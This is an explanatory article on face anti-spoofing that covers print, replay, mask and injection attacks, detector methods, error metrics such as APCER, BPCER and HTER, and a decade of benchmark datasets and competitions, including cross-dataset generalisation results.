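# What the face anti-spoofing arms race shows about detectors keeping pace with generators

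## What is face anti-spoofing, and how are its detectors scored?

Face anti-spoofing is the task of telling whether the face in front of a camera is live or an imitation, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video playing on a phone. Banks rely on it when customers open accounts from home with a selfie, and border agencies need it at unattended gates. Vendors call it liveness detection. Its formal name is presentation attack detection, the term used in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing these systems. A presentation attack is an attempt to mislead a recognition system by showing something to its camera.

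A generator is whatever produces an imitation, such as a printer, a mask maker or a video model. A detector is the system that scores an input as genuine or imitation. Public datasets of attacks on face recognition go back to 2010, so they provide a long record of how detectors fared as imitations improved. The same contest is now under way between AI models that write text and the detectors meant to recognise their output, and between AI models and the monitors that oversee them.

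### Why a good photograph gets past face recognition

Face recognition tells people apart. When a user claims to be a particular enrolled person, a neural network turns the camera image into a template, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and the system compares it with the template it stored at enrolment. A common comparison is cosine similarity,

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

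which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Above a set threshold, the system accepts the user. Nothing in this calculation depends on the face being alive.

Training makes the problem worse because developers want one person to produce nearly the same template in any pose or light. The network therefore learns to discount that kind of variation, including the small loss of colour and sharpness in a good print. In *Deeply Vulnerable*, Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017) tested three publicly available recognition networks on printed photos and on photos and videos replayed on screens. The networks accepted more than 90% of the attacks in every test, and often more than 98%.

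Better face recognition does not help a system reject spoofs, and the most accurate recognisers seem to be the easiest to fool. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such studies and finds acceptance rates above 90% for prints and replays, with few exceptions. The notable exception was an older statistical method, which also rejected many genuine users.

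An anti-spoofing detector therefore adds a second score, for whether the camera is seeing a live face or a copy, such as a photo. *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to combine the detector with the recogniser. In a serial system, the detector runs first and rejected images never reach the recogniser. In a parallel system, both scores are merged into a single decision. Either way, an attack has to satisfy both components, but the recogniser accepts almost any decent photo of the right person, so the detector is almost the only obstacle.

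### What attackers present

Most attacks start from pictures that the victim has already put online. Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*, sort them roughly by effort:

- **Photo.** The attacker holds up a print, or a screen showing a still image. Bending the print gives it some of the curvature of a face. Cutting holes for the eyes and mouth lets the attacker blink and speak through it, which defeats detectors that look for blinking.
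- **Replayed video.** A phone or tablet plays a recording of the victim, so the imitation blinks and moves by itself. A deepfake, a video in which software has swapped one face for another, works here too.
- **Rigid mask.** Paper, resin, plaster or plastic reproduces the shape of the face. Software can build the 3D model from two or more photos, though a realistic mask usually takes at least three from different angles.
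- **Flexible mask.** Silicone or latex moves with the wearer's own face. With any well-made 3D mask, measuring depth stops being much use.

Some attacks cover only part of the face, with printed glasses, for instance, or make-up.

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's signal with a digital image or video, typically through a virtual camera, which is software that a phone or computer treats as a real camera. A deepfake played on a tablet in front of the lens is a presentation attack, but it becomes an injection attack if the attacker feeds it into the system as a file. ISO/IEC's testing standard covers only attacks at the capture device, so a good result under it doesn't show how well a system resists injection.

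Attackers also differ in whether their goal is impersonation or evasion. An impersonator tries to pass as a specific person, for example to get into that person's bank account. An evader tries to avoid being recognised, as when someone on a casino's exclusion list wears a mask. Evaders can use a wider range of disguises because they don't need to look like anyone else.

### How detectors look for an imitation

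A passive detector classifies an image or video without requiring the user to do anything. Printing and re-photographing a face blurs fine skin texture, and screens can leave moiré patterns, the wavy interference between two pixel grids. In video, a printed face and its printed background move together, while a live head moves independently of the wall behind it. Some detectors check for the faint periodic colour change that blood flow produces in skin.

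Active detectors prompt a response and check it. The user turns their head or reads out a word, or the system changes the lighting and examines how the face reflects it. An ordinary recorded video cannot show the right response to a prompt that its maker did not foresee. The drawbacks are that genuine users have to spend time following instructions, and that a person in a good mask can follow them too.

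Software methods work on images from an ordinary camera. Sensor-based methods add hardware, such as a near-infrared, thermal or depth camera, to measure properties that distinguish skin from a print or a screen. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues note that dedicated sensors tend to detect more attacks, but that cost and scarcity have kept them out of most systems. A passport office that receives a portrait taken in a shop cannot use such sensors because it has only the image. Much of the published research therefore concerns passive software, the cheapest kind of detector to deploy and test, and attacks that defeat it will not necessarily defeat a phone with a depth sensor.

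### The two errors and the threshold between them

A detector can make two kinds of error. The missed-attack rate, called the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) in the ISO/IEC standard, is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The false-alarm rate, called the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), is the share of genuine inputs that it rejects as attacks. The standard defines the missed-attack rate separately for each "species" of attack, meaning each method of making the imitation, because a detector may catch every paper print but miss every silicone mask.

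Both errors come from one score. In the convention of Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, the evaluation by the US standards institute NIST, a detector gives each input a number from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack), and the operator picks a threshold T:

false-alarm rate = share of genuine inputs scoring T or higher

missed-attack rate = share of attacks scoring below T

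A hypothetical detector gives five genuine faces the scores −0.8, −0.6, −0.5, −0.1 and 0.3, and five attacks the scores −0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The two groups' scores overlap, so no threshold classifies all ten correctly.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Missed-attack rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 40% | 20% |

Raising the threshold rejects fewer genuine users but lets in more attackers. A bank would want something like the top row. Border gates handle huge numbers of honest travellers and have few staff to check the ones a machine rejects, so their operators would lean towards the bottom row. Because these needs differ, Ngan and colleagues report each error rate with the other held at 1%. They use the missed-attack rate at a 1% false-alarm rate for convenience, and the false-alarm rate at a 1% missed-attack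 rate for security.

Research papers often combine the two error rates into a single number. The half total error rate (HTER) is the average in the last column, normally at a threshold that the researchers fixed beforehand on separate data; random guessing gives 50%. ACER is a similar average, used in papers that follow the standard's terms. The equal error rate (EER) is the error at the threshold where the two rates are equal, which is 20% in the example. The area under the curve (AUC), which needs no threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine input; random guessing gives 0.5. The example has 25 possible pairs of an attack and a genuine input, and the attack scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88.

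These summary scores leave out important information. All three rows of the table have the same HTER, but one setting stops every attack and another lets 40% through. AUC measures how well the scores rank the inputs, so a detector with an excellent AUC can still fail badly if its operator keeps using a threshold that no longer suits the incoming images.

That last problem arises in practice. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive detectors on selfies that 634 paid volunteers took with three phone models. The vendors had set their thresholds to reject 1% of genuine users, and the researchers allowed up to 3% on the phone where each detector did worst. Seven of the nine stayed within that limit in office light, but only one did in near-darkness. The study used only genuine faces,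 so it doesn't show whether the detectors that rejected more people in the dark would also have caught more attacks.

### What the rates mean when attacks are rare

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 online sign-ups, of which 500 (0.5%) are attacks and 99,500 are genuine. Its detector has a missed-attack rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 490 | 500 |
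| Genuine applicants | 96,515 | 2,985 | 99,500 |
| Total | 96,525 | 3,475 | 100,000 |

Ten attacks pass. The detector raises 3,475 alarms, and 2,985 of them, or 86%, are for genuine applicants. A clerk who reviews the rejections will see about six genuine applicants for every attacker, and may well get into the habit of approving people. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.5%. With the same detector, that would require a higher threshold, which would let more than ten attacks through.

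This doesn't show up in benchmarks, because attacks are common in them. One protocol of Replay-Attack, a widely used dataset from 2012, contains 1,000 attack videos and 200 genuine ones. With the same two error rates, the bank's detector would raise 980 correct alarms and 6 false ones on these videos, so more than 99% of its alarms would be correct.

### A fixed test set and an adaptive attacker

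The missed-attack rate depends as much on the attacks as on the detector, though all these calculations treat it as a property of the detector. A fixed test set contains past imitations in proportions that someone chose, and it stays the same whatever the detector does. An adaptive attacker who fails with a print tries a mask instead, and keeps using the mask if it works.

ISO/IEC give an example with ten species of attack, each presented 100 times. System1 detects every attack of nine species and none of the tenth, for an overall detection rate of 90%. System2 detects 85% of each species, so System1 scores higher on the test set. If the bank's 500 attackers are spread evenly over the ten species, 50 get past System1 and 75 get past System2. But if they learn that System1 misses the tenth species and all switch to it, all 500 get past System1, while 75 still get past System2.

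The standard's partial remedy is to report the missed-attack rate of the most successful species that an attacker of given skill and resources could use. By that measure, System1 scores 100% and System2 15%. But a test covers only the species that the testers thought to make. For fingerprint readers, ISO/IEC estimates that known materials alone yield tens of thousands of species, counting variations in mixture, thickness and moisture. It warns that error rates measured on one set of attack instruments cannot be assumed to hold for another, and that a more practised tester may get a higher rate from the same recipe.

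The T-shirt attack that Ibsen and colleagues studied shows how little effort an adaptation can take. The attacker prints the victim's face on a shirt, wears it under a jacket, then opens the jacket at the camera and covers their own face. In earlier tests, two recognition systems accepted about 99% of such attempts. Among ordinary detectors, which examine a cropped picture of the face, the best combination had an equal error rate of about 12.5%. Ibsen and colleagues then added a simple rule, which compares the height of the lowest face in the picture with the top of the person's outline and raises an alarm if the gap is too large. On their database of 1,608 attacks and 152 genuine presentations, the rule separated the two perfectly. They note that it would not stop an attacker who managed to hold the printed face up in front of their own, and for that case they suggest using the detectors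 that examine the cropped face.

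## How did the methods and benchmarks develop, and how fast was each benchmark mastered?

Researchers mastered several public face anti-spoofing benchmarks within three years of publication, and some within months. Mastering a benchmark means getting close to zero error on its own test recordings. These show different people from the training recordings, but the same team usually made both, with the same cameras and printers and in the same rooms. A detector that masters a benchmark can therefore recognise those particular imitations filmed under those conditions.

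### Eleven datasets in eleven years

Before 2010, research groups mostly tested on private collections, so nobody could compare their results fairly. Anjos and Marcel (2011) complained in *Counter-Measures to Photo Attacks in Face Recognition* that people had known of the threat for nearly a decade without agreeing on how to build or test a detector. The table lists the main public datasets. Its descriptions come mostly from *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras* (Ming, Visani and colleagues, 2020), and those of the two newest datasets come from *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (Yu, Komulainen and colleagues, 2021).

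| Dataset | Size | Attacks | Gap it filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA (2010) | 15 people, 12,614 images | Printed photos, moved and bent | Earlier collections were private |
| Print-Attack (2011) | 50 people, 400 videos | Printed photos, hand-held or fixed to a wall | NUAA had no video and no separate data for choosing a threshold |
| CASIA-FASD (2012) | 50 people, 600 videos | Bent photos, photos with eye holes, replayed videos | Earlier attacks were all prints |
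| Replay-Attack (2012) | 50 people, 1,200 videos | Prints, plus photos and videos on a phone or tablet | CASIA-FASD had no separate threshold data and no proof that its attacks fool a recogniser |
| 3DMAD (2013) | 17 people, 255 videos | Hard resin masks | Earlier attacks were flat or nearly flat |
| MSU-MFSD (2015) | 35 people in the public version | Printed photos and replayed videos | No earlier dataset showed genuine users filmed with a phone |
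| OULU-NPU (2017) | 55 people, 4,950 videos | Prints from two printers, videos on two screens | Earlier tests repeated the training conditions |
| SiW (2018) | 165 people, 4,620 videos | Prints, and videos on four devices | Earlier datasets had no labelled variety of pose and expression |
| CASIA-SURF (2019) | 1,000 people, 21,000 clips | Six kinds of cut-out photo | Earlier datasets were too small for large networks, and few had depth or infrared images |
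| CelebA-Spoof (2020) | 10,177 people, 625,537 images | Prints, cut paper, replays, paper masks | Earlier competition data came only from indoors |
| HiFiMask (2021) | 75 people, 54,600 videos | Transparent, plaster and resin masks | Earlier datasets had few masks of few types |

### Blinks, movement and texture

The oldest detectors looked for signs of life, such as blinking. A blink detector finds the eyes in each frame, classifies them as open or closed, and counts a blink when they close and reopen. A blink rules out an ordinary photo, but the absence of one over a few seconds doesn't prove the face is fake, because genuine users sometimes stare without blinking. Some detectors can also mistake the shaking of a hand-held photo for blinking.

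Anjos and Marcel's first detector for Print-Attack checked instead whether the face and the background move together, as they do in a hand-held print. A simple way to measure movement is to subtract each frame from the next and average the change over a region R of the picture:

movement in R at time t = average over R of |brightness at t − brightness at t − 1|

Doing this for the face and for the background gives two series of numbers. If they rise and fall together, the detector flags an attack. The method had a half total error rate (HTER) of 8.98% on Print-Attack. It has trouble with a plain background, where movement barely changes the pixels, and with a print taped to a wall, which doesn't move.

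Texture turned out to be the stronger clue. Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, in *On the Effectiveness of Local Binary Patterns in Face Anti-spoofing*, the 2012 paper that introduced Replay-Attack, describe a simple version:

1. Find the face and shrink it to 64 × 64 pixels.
2. Compare each pixel with its eight neighbours, going round in a circle. Write 1 for a neighbour at least as bright as the centre and 0 for a darker one. If the centre has brightness 90 and the neighbours have 95, 97, 92, 88, 85, 84, 87 and 91, the result is 11100001. This is the pixel's local binary pattern.
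3. Count how often each pattern occurs. There are 256 possible patterns, but the detector keeps separate counts only for the 58 that switch between 0 and 1 at most twice around the circle, which correspond to simple features such as edges and spots. All the others share one count, so 59 numbers describe the face.
4. Feed the 59 numbers to a classifier, which has learned from labelled examples which mixtures of patterns come from skin and which from paper or a screen.

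The patterns record only which pixel is brighter, so they stay the same when a lamp lightens the whole face but change when a printer adds dots or a second camera blurs the pores.

In 2011 the first public competition compared these ideas on Print-Attack. Chakka, Anjos and colleagues (2011), in *Competition on Counter Measures to 2-D Facial Spoofing Attacks*, report that six university teams developed their detectors on 240 labelled videos and then scored 160 unlabelled ones. Three teams made no errors, and two of those used only local binary patterns. Two more teams made one error each. The competition was held at the conference where Anjos and Marcel presented the dataset, so the first published error rate on Print-Attack and the first perfect score came out together.

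However, the test set contained only 80 attacks, so even with none missed, the true missed-attack rate could be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level. That limit may be higher, because the calculation treats the videos as independent even though each person in the dataset appears in several of them.

### Attacks on screens

Replay-Attack added phone and tablet screens, and texture detectors made many more errors on it. One of the perfect entries of 2011, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, had measured how far a video's pattern counts lay from a reference set of counts. Chingovska and colleagues tried a close relative of that method on Replay-Attack and got an HTER of 34.0%. With the same 59 numbers, a linear classifier reduced the error to 17.2%, and a support vector machine, which can draw a curved boundary between the two classes, reduced it to 15.2%. Describing the face with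 833 numbers instead of 59 lowered it only to 13.9%. They concluded that different attacks leave different traces and that no single clue detects them all.

Detectors took about a year to get the error down to zero. *The 2nd Competition on Counter Measures to 2D Face Spoofing Attacks* (Chingovska, Yang and colleagues, 2013) describes eight entries. The two that made no errors both combined texture with motion. Entries that relied on a single kind of clue did worst. One, which amplified the tiny colour changes that the pulse causes in skin, had an HTER of 9.1%. Another, which looked for the noise that re-filming adds to a video, had an HTER of 15.6%.

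The two perfect scores from 2013 deserve less trust than those from 2011, because the 2013 entrants had the test videos from the start. For the final round, the organisers only removed the labels and cut each video to 100 frames from a random starting point, so a team could have unintentionally tuned its detector to the test recordings.

Chingovska and colleagues declared the attacks in Replay-Attack defeated and suggested 3D masks as the next step. 3DMAD supplied masks of only 17 people's faces, and one operator wore them all.

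### The 2017 competition changed the test conditions

OULU-NPU, from the University of Oulu in Finland, was the first of these datasets with built-in tests of how well detectors work when conditions change. It contains videos of 55 people, filmed with six phones in three sessions, each in a different place with different light. Its four protocols hold back a session, a printer and a screen, a phone, or all of these until the final test.

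Boulkenafet, Komulainen and colleagues report on the 13 teams that entered in 2017 in *A Competition on Generalized Software-based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Mobile Scenarios*. None of the teams looked for blinking, mouth movements or changes of expression. Researchers had started with these signs of life, but within about a decade competitors had dropped them. A likely reason is that half of OULU-NPU's attacks were replayed videos, in which the victim blinks, and no clip lasted more than five seconds.

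Their errors appear below as ACER, the average of the false-alarm rate and the missed-attack rate for the type of attack that gets through most often. The organisers supplied the baseline, a texture detector that applies local binary patterns to colour as well as brightness.

| What was new in the test | Baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Room and lighting | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Printer and screen | 14.6% | 2.5% |
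| Phone | 11.4% | 3.8% |
| All of these | 26.3% | 10.0% |

One of two versions of a detector from the Spanish research centre Gradiant had the best result in every row. The detector compressed the changes over a whole video into a single picture and then computed colour textures on it, so it still used motion, but no longer as a sign of life. Neural networks mostly did worse than this hand-designed method. Boulkenafet and colleagues suspected that the public datasets were too small to train them properly.

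Each team also reported its error on development videos, which showed new people but otherwise matched the training videos. Earlier benchmarks had used this kind of test, and most teams did very well on it. Gradiant's winning detectors had error rates of about 1%. A Chinese team, NWPU, had exactly 0% under all four protocols, which would have counted as mastering the dataset by the standard of 2011 or 2013, but its ACER in the final tests was between 15.2% and 37.5%.

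New rooms and lighting mainly caused false alarms, while new printers and screens mainly caused missed attacks. Boulkenafet and colleagues attributed the false alarms partly to the dataset, in which genuine users appeared in three different settings but the operators filmed all the attacks in the same laboratory set-up, so the attacks changed little between sessions. The hardest protocol has only 20 genuine videos for each phone, so a single false alarm adds five percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

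### Networks that predict depth

A network that learns only from the labels "genuine" and "attack" can use any difference between the two groups to separate them. If all the attacks in the training data were recorded in one room, the network may learn to recognise the room. From about 2018, researchers made this harder by requiring networks to produce a more detailed answer than a label.

They trained a network to turn an ordinary colour image into a depth map, a grid of numbers for how far each part of the face stands out towards the camera. For a genuine face, the target map comes from other software, which fits a 3D face model to the image. For a print or screen, the target is zero everywhere, because the surface is flat. Training reduces the average squared error over the grid:

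loss = average over all grid positions of (predicted depth − target depth)²

In use, the detector averages the predicted depths, and a value near zero means an attack. The network has to infer depth from shading and texture, without a sensor, and must do so at every position, so recognising the room is not enough. Like a depth sensor, the method is little use against a good 3D mask.

Central difference convolution, from an Oulu team led by Zitong Yu, changed the basic operation inside such networks. An ordinary convolution computes a weighted sum of the values around each position p,

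y(p) = Σ w(n) · x(p + n),

where n runs over the nine positions of a 3 × 3 patch and the network learns the weights w. The new operation mixes in the differences between each value and the centre:

y(p) = θ · Σ w(n) · [x(p + n) − x(p)] + (1 − θ) · Σ w(n) · x(p + n)

With θ = 0 this is the ordinary convolution, and with θ = 1 it uses only the differences. If brighter light adds 20 to every value in the patch, the differences do not change, so the first term stays the same. Local binary patterns also compare each pixel with its neighbours, but they keep only the sign of each difference, whereas the convolution also keeps its size and learns how much weight to give it.

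By 2020 these two ideas together gave the best results on OULU-NPU. Ming and colleagues report that CDCN++, a network of this type whose layout was partly chosen by a search program, had an ACER of 0.2% with a new room and lighting, compared with 12.9% for the 2017 baseline. When the phone, printer and screen were also new, its ACER rose to 5.0%.

### Bigger datasets and company teams

All entrants in the 2011 and 2013 competitions came from universities and research institutes. Three companies took part in 2017, and companies dominated from 2019, supplying 10 of the 13 finalists that year and 13 of the 18 in the 2021 mask competition, including the top six. The Russian-founded company VisionLabs won in 2019 and 2021, and also won the colour-image track of a 2020 contest.

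The 2019 competition used CASIA-SURF, which pairs each colour image with a depth image and a near-infrared image. The organisers scored each detector by the share of genuine images it accepted when its threshold let through one attack image in 10,000. The dataset's baseline accepted 56.8%, and VisionLabs reached 99.9% within the eleven weeks of the contest. The organisers had intended to test detectors on unfamiliar attacks, so the training photos had the eyes, nose and sometimes mouth cut out, while the test photos had other cut-outs. But in the last days of the contest they released the labels of a validation set that contained the same three kinds of cut-out as the test set, and teams could train on it.

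A stricter competition in 2020 used CeFA, a dataset of 1,607 people that its makers built after finding that detectors' accuracy varied with ethnicity. Teams trained their detectors on replayed videos of one ethnic group and were tested on prints and masks of two others, and they could not use outside data. With colour images alone, the baseline had an ACER of 36.6%, and the 11 finalists ranged from 2.7% to 38.1%. In the track that added depth and infrared images, the Oulu team beat seven other finalists with an ACER of 1.0%.

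When Yu and colleagues compared these colour detectors at a stricter threshold, which let through one attack in 1,000, most of those below first place accepted almost no genuine users, a practical problem that the average error rate does not show. The Oulu team's entry was among those that did badly, although it had come second with an ACER of 4.8%.

Later in 2020, 19 teams made valid submissions to a nine-week competition on CelebA-Spoof. The winner, ZOLOZ, separated every genuine image from every attack. The official results give its performance at a missed-attack rate of one in a million, but the test set had only about 62,000 images, so this can only mean that no attack got through. Each of the top three teams used an ensemble, combining the scores of networks with at least five different designs. Yu and colleagues were unimpressed by the test because the organisers had divided the dataset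 only by person, so the cameras, lighting and attacks in the test images closely resembled those in training.

In 2021, 195 teams signed up for a competition on HiFiMask. Each team had to submit a single network, with a limit on how much computation it used. The test set included plaster masks, cameras and kinds of lighting that were not in the training data. Some videos have light that flickers at the rate of a human pulse, to mislead detectors that look for blood flow. VisionLabs had the lowest ACER, 3.1%, missing 3.8% of the masks and rejecting 2.3% of genuine faces. That same year, the lowest error on still images in LivDet-Face, a competition with no official training data, was 16.5%.

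### How long each benchmark lasted

The next table compares the first result on each dataset with the best later one. For OULU-NPU, CASIA-SURF and CeFA, the first result is the organisers' baseline.

| Dataset | First result | Best result | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA | AUC 0.95 (2010) | HTER 2.5% (2011), disputed | 1 |
| Print-Attack | HTER 9.0% (2011) | HTER 0% (2011) | Under 1 |
| CASIA-FASD | EER 17% (2012) | HTER 2.3% (by 2020) | At most 8 |
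| Replay-Attack | HTER 15.2% (2012) | HTER 0% (2013) | 1 |
| OULU-NPU, new room and lighting | ACER 12.9% (2017) | ACER 0.2% (2020) | 3 |
| OULU-NPU, everything new | ACER 26.3% (2017) | ACER 5.0% (2020) | 3, not mastered |
| CASIA-SURF | ACER 2.4% (2019) | ACER 0.1% (2019) | Under 1 |
| CeFA, colour images | ACER 36.6% (2020) | ACER 2.7% (2020) | Under 1, not mastered |

The HTER of 2.5% that an Oulu team reported on NUAA in 2011 is doubtful because of a programming error. The team used the 833-number description that Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel later tried on Replay-Attack. When those three wrote their own version of the program, they got 13.2% on NUAA, but with the numbers the Oulu team had computed, they got 4.2%. They traced the gap to a rounding error in the Oulu team's software, which changed about 4% of the patterns in some test images. Nobody could explain why the faulty version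 worked better. NUAA also has no separate data for setting a threshold, so researchers had to set it on part of the training data, where their detectors made almost no errors.

CASIA-FASD seems to have lasted longest. None of the competitions from 2011 to 2021 used it, so teams never had a shared deadline for tuning their detectors to it. It also mixes three levels of image quality. Its best result in the table came from a network that combined small patches of the face with a predicted depth map. The same network had an HTER of 0.7% on Replay-Attack, slightly worse than the perfect scores of 2013, which is another reason to be wary of those scores.

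The measures differ too much for exact comparisons of speed. HTER usually pools all attacks, while the 2017 competition counted only the most successful type. A weak baseline also makes progress look faster. But the difference between easy and hard tests is too large to come from the choice of measure. When the test recordings closely matched the training recordings, the lowest error usually fell below 1% within a year or so. The best colour-image detectors still had errors of about 3% to 5% when the organisers changed several conditions together or tested on unfamiliar masks.

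Even OULU-NPU's hardest protocol stays within one dataset, and in 2020 detectors trained on one dataset often still had error rates of around 30% on another. The competitions up to 2021 also left out digitally injected faces. Yu and colleagues proposed a contest that would cover physical and digital attacks together, and one followed in 2024. None of these contests included an adaptive attacker. Teams could adjust their detectors to the data for weeks, while the recorded attacks stayed the same.

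## Does a detector still work with an unfamiliar camera, room or dataset?

In 2013, a detector with an error rate of 8.5% on one dataset did worse than random guessing on another. By 2026, the best detectors had average error rates of 1% to 4% on similar tests. Much of that improvement is real, but the tests use old datasets, and many published figures depend on a threshold that nobody could have set in advance.

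### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one or more datasets and test it on another, which a different team filmed with different cameras, people and rooms. De Freitas Pereira, Anjos and colleagues trained detectors on each of Replay-Attack and CASIA-FASD, then the two largest video datasets, and tested them on the other in *Can face anti-spoofing countermeasures work in a real world scenario?* (2013).

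The study used three published detectors. The motion detector, from the Print-Attack paper, checked whether the face and the background moved together. The texture detector described each face with 59 counts of local binary patterns (LBP). LBP-TOP extended those patterns to video by computing them on ordinary frames and on slices that show how one row or column of pixels changes over time. At the time, LBP-TOP was the most accurate method on both datasets.

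The researchers set each threshold where the two error rates were equal on development videos from the training dataset, then used it unchanged in the test.

The table gives the half total error rate (HTER) in percent. Its last two columns show two attempts at a repair.

| Detector | Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset | Trained on both together | One copy per dataset, scores added |
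|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Replay-Attack | 11.79 | 50.25 | 24.14 | 12.39 |
| Motion | CASIA-FASD | 30.33 | 48.28 | 43.30 | 32.08 |
| LBP | Replay-Attack | 15.45 | 47.05 | 19.07 | 21.66 |
| LBP | CASIA-FASD | 23.19 | 57.90 | 45.92 | 47.16 |
| LBP-TOP | Replay-Attack | 8.51 | 50.64 | 10.67 | 26.04 |
| LBP-TOP | CASIA-FASD | 23.75 | 61.33 | 42.04 | 38.18 |

When tested on the dataset they were not trained on, all three detectors did about as badly as guessing, or worse. LBP-TOP, the best of them when trained and tested on the same dataset, had the highest error of all when trained on Replay-Attack and tested on CASIA-FASD. An HTER above 50% means the detector accepted a larger share of the attacks than of the genuine users. A threshold that is far too high or low cannot cause this by itself, because accepting or rejecting everyone gives exactly 50%. Some cue must have had the opposite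 meaning in the new dataset.

Training on both datasets together helped but did not restore the original accuracy. LBP-TOP came close to it on Replay-Attack, but its error on CASIA-FASD was still 42.04%. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues suspected that Replay-Attack dominated the training because it has twice as many videos.

Adding the scores of two separately trained copies worked well for the motion detector, whose errors were within two percentage points of the originals. It worked badly for the texture detectors. Their classifiers had kept about 35% of the training examples to define the boundary between the classes, a sign that they had memorised the data rather than found a general rule. Both repairs also used training videos from the same dataset as the test videos, and there was no third video dataset to check them on.

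### Recording shortcuts

A detector can learn to recognise the room, the camera, the file compression, the background or how steadily someone held the phone, if any of these happens to differ between attacks and genuine faces in the training data.

Suppose that in one dataset the camera stood on a tripod for 95% of the attacks and 5% of the genuine videos. Printing dots appear in 80% of the attacks, and similar patterns appear in 10% of the genuine videos. A detector that flags steady videos has an HTER of 5%, and one that flags dots has an HTER of 15%, so training favours steadiness. In a second dataset, the camera is steady for 30% of the attacks and 60% of the genuine videos, because the users sat at laptops. The steadiness detector now misses 70% of the attacks and rejects 60% of the genuine users, so its HTER rises to 65%, while the dot detector's stays at 15%.

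Jia, Guo and colleagues (2020) found a real case much like this when they rebuilt 30 detectors and tested them across three datasets for *Face presentation attack detection in mobile scenarios*. In one dataset, Replay-Mobile, a fixed support held the phone that filmed the screen attacks, while the genuine videos contain a lot of movement. A motion detector had an average error (ACER) of only about 1% on those attacks. On printed photos, its error was 1.1% with a fixed support and 17.6% when someone held the print.

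The same detector, when trained on all of Replay-Mobile, had an error of 11.6% on that dataset and 61.2% on OULU-NPU. When it was trained on OULU-NPU instead, its error fell from 28.4% on that dataset to 2.3% on Replay-Mobile. Jia and colleagues attribute both changes to the different amounts of movement in the two datasets. So a good result on an unfamiliar dataset can be luck too, if the new recordings happen to exaggerate the cue the detector relies on.

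Texture detectors also lost accuracy. One that used colour patterns had an error of 1.7% on Replay-Mobile and 36.4% on OULU-NPU. The best of the 30 detectors, a neural network called ResNet-50, had an average error of 29.2% across all the cross-dataset tests, which Jia and colleagues considered far from good enough for practical use.

Two datasets usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which recording difference causes a detector to fail. Replay-Attack's team filmed with a laptop webcam, CASIA-FASD's with two webcams and a Sony camera, and OULU-NPU's with six phones. *Generalized Presentation Attack Detection* (Costa-Pazo, Jiménez-Cabello and colleagues, 2019) tried to separate the causes. It came from Gradiant, the research centre that won the 2017 competition, and described how enthusiasm in the field had turned to disappointment as error rates rose tenfold on other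 datasets. The team merged ten datasets and labelled every recording by attack, camera type, lighting and face size, so that researchers could change one of these at a time.

### The four-dataset test and the main remedies

Most researchers instead adopted a simpler test with four datasets: MSU-MFSD, Replay-Attack, CASIA-FASD and OULU-NPU. They train a detector on three, test it on the fourth, repeat this until each dataset has been used for testing, and average the four errors. The attacks in all four are mainly prints and replays, so the test mostly measures how well a detector copes with new cameras, rooms and people.

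One remedy, adversarial feature alignment, tries to remove traces of the dataset from what the detector uses. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a second network tries to work out from these which dataset the image came from. The feature network trains to minimise

loss = error in separating attacks from genuine faces − λ × error in naming the dataset,

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. If a camera's noise gives the dataset away, training pushes that noise out of the features. MADDG, a method of this kind from 2019, had an average HTER of 23.1%.

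Aligning everything can go too far, because attacks differ between datasets. SSDG, from 2020, therefore aligns only the genuine faces across datasets and lets the attacks vary. Its best version had an average error of 11.3%.

Meta-learning rehearses the test during training. At each step, the program sets one training dataset aside, works out how the others would change the network's weights θ, and then measures the error of the changed network on the dataset it set aside:

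θ′ = θ − α × gradient of L(others, θ)

minimise L(others, θ) + L(set aside, θ′)

Here L is the error on the named data and α is the size of the step. The second term penalizes changes that exploit a quirk of two datasets, because they usually won't help on another one. RFM, a meta-learning method from 2020, had an average error of 17.0%.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) uses eight kinds of synthetic augmentation, which are artificial changes that add variety to the training images. Simulated blur from a trembling hand or low resolution leaves an image's label unchanged. Adding a printer's colour distortion or a screen's moiré pattern to a genuine image changes its label to "attack". The same face, room and camera then appear under both labels, and only the traces of copying distinguish the genuine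 images from the simulated attacks.

Synthetic training data is not a full substitute for real attacks. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector only on a synthetic dataset and tested it on the four real ones. Its average HTER was 21.4%, the lowest of the 13 methods compared. That was still more than twice the 9.1% it reached when trained on three real datasets.

### Networks that have already seen millions of pictures

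The lowest errors came from foundation models, which are networks already trained on huge, general image collections. A self-supervised model such as Meta's DINOv2 learns from unlabeled images. A vision-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP learns to match images with captions, so a detector built on CLIP can compare a camera image with phrases such as "a photo of a real face" and "a photo of a fake face".

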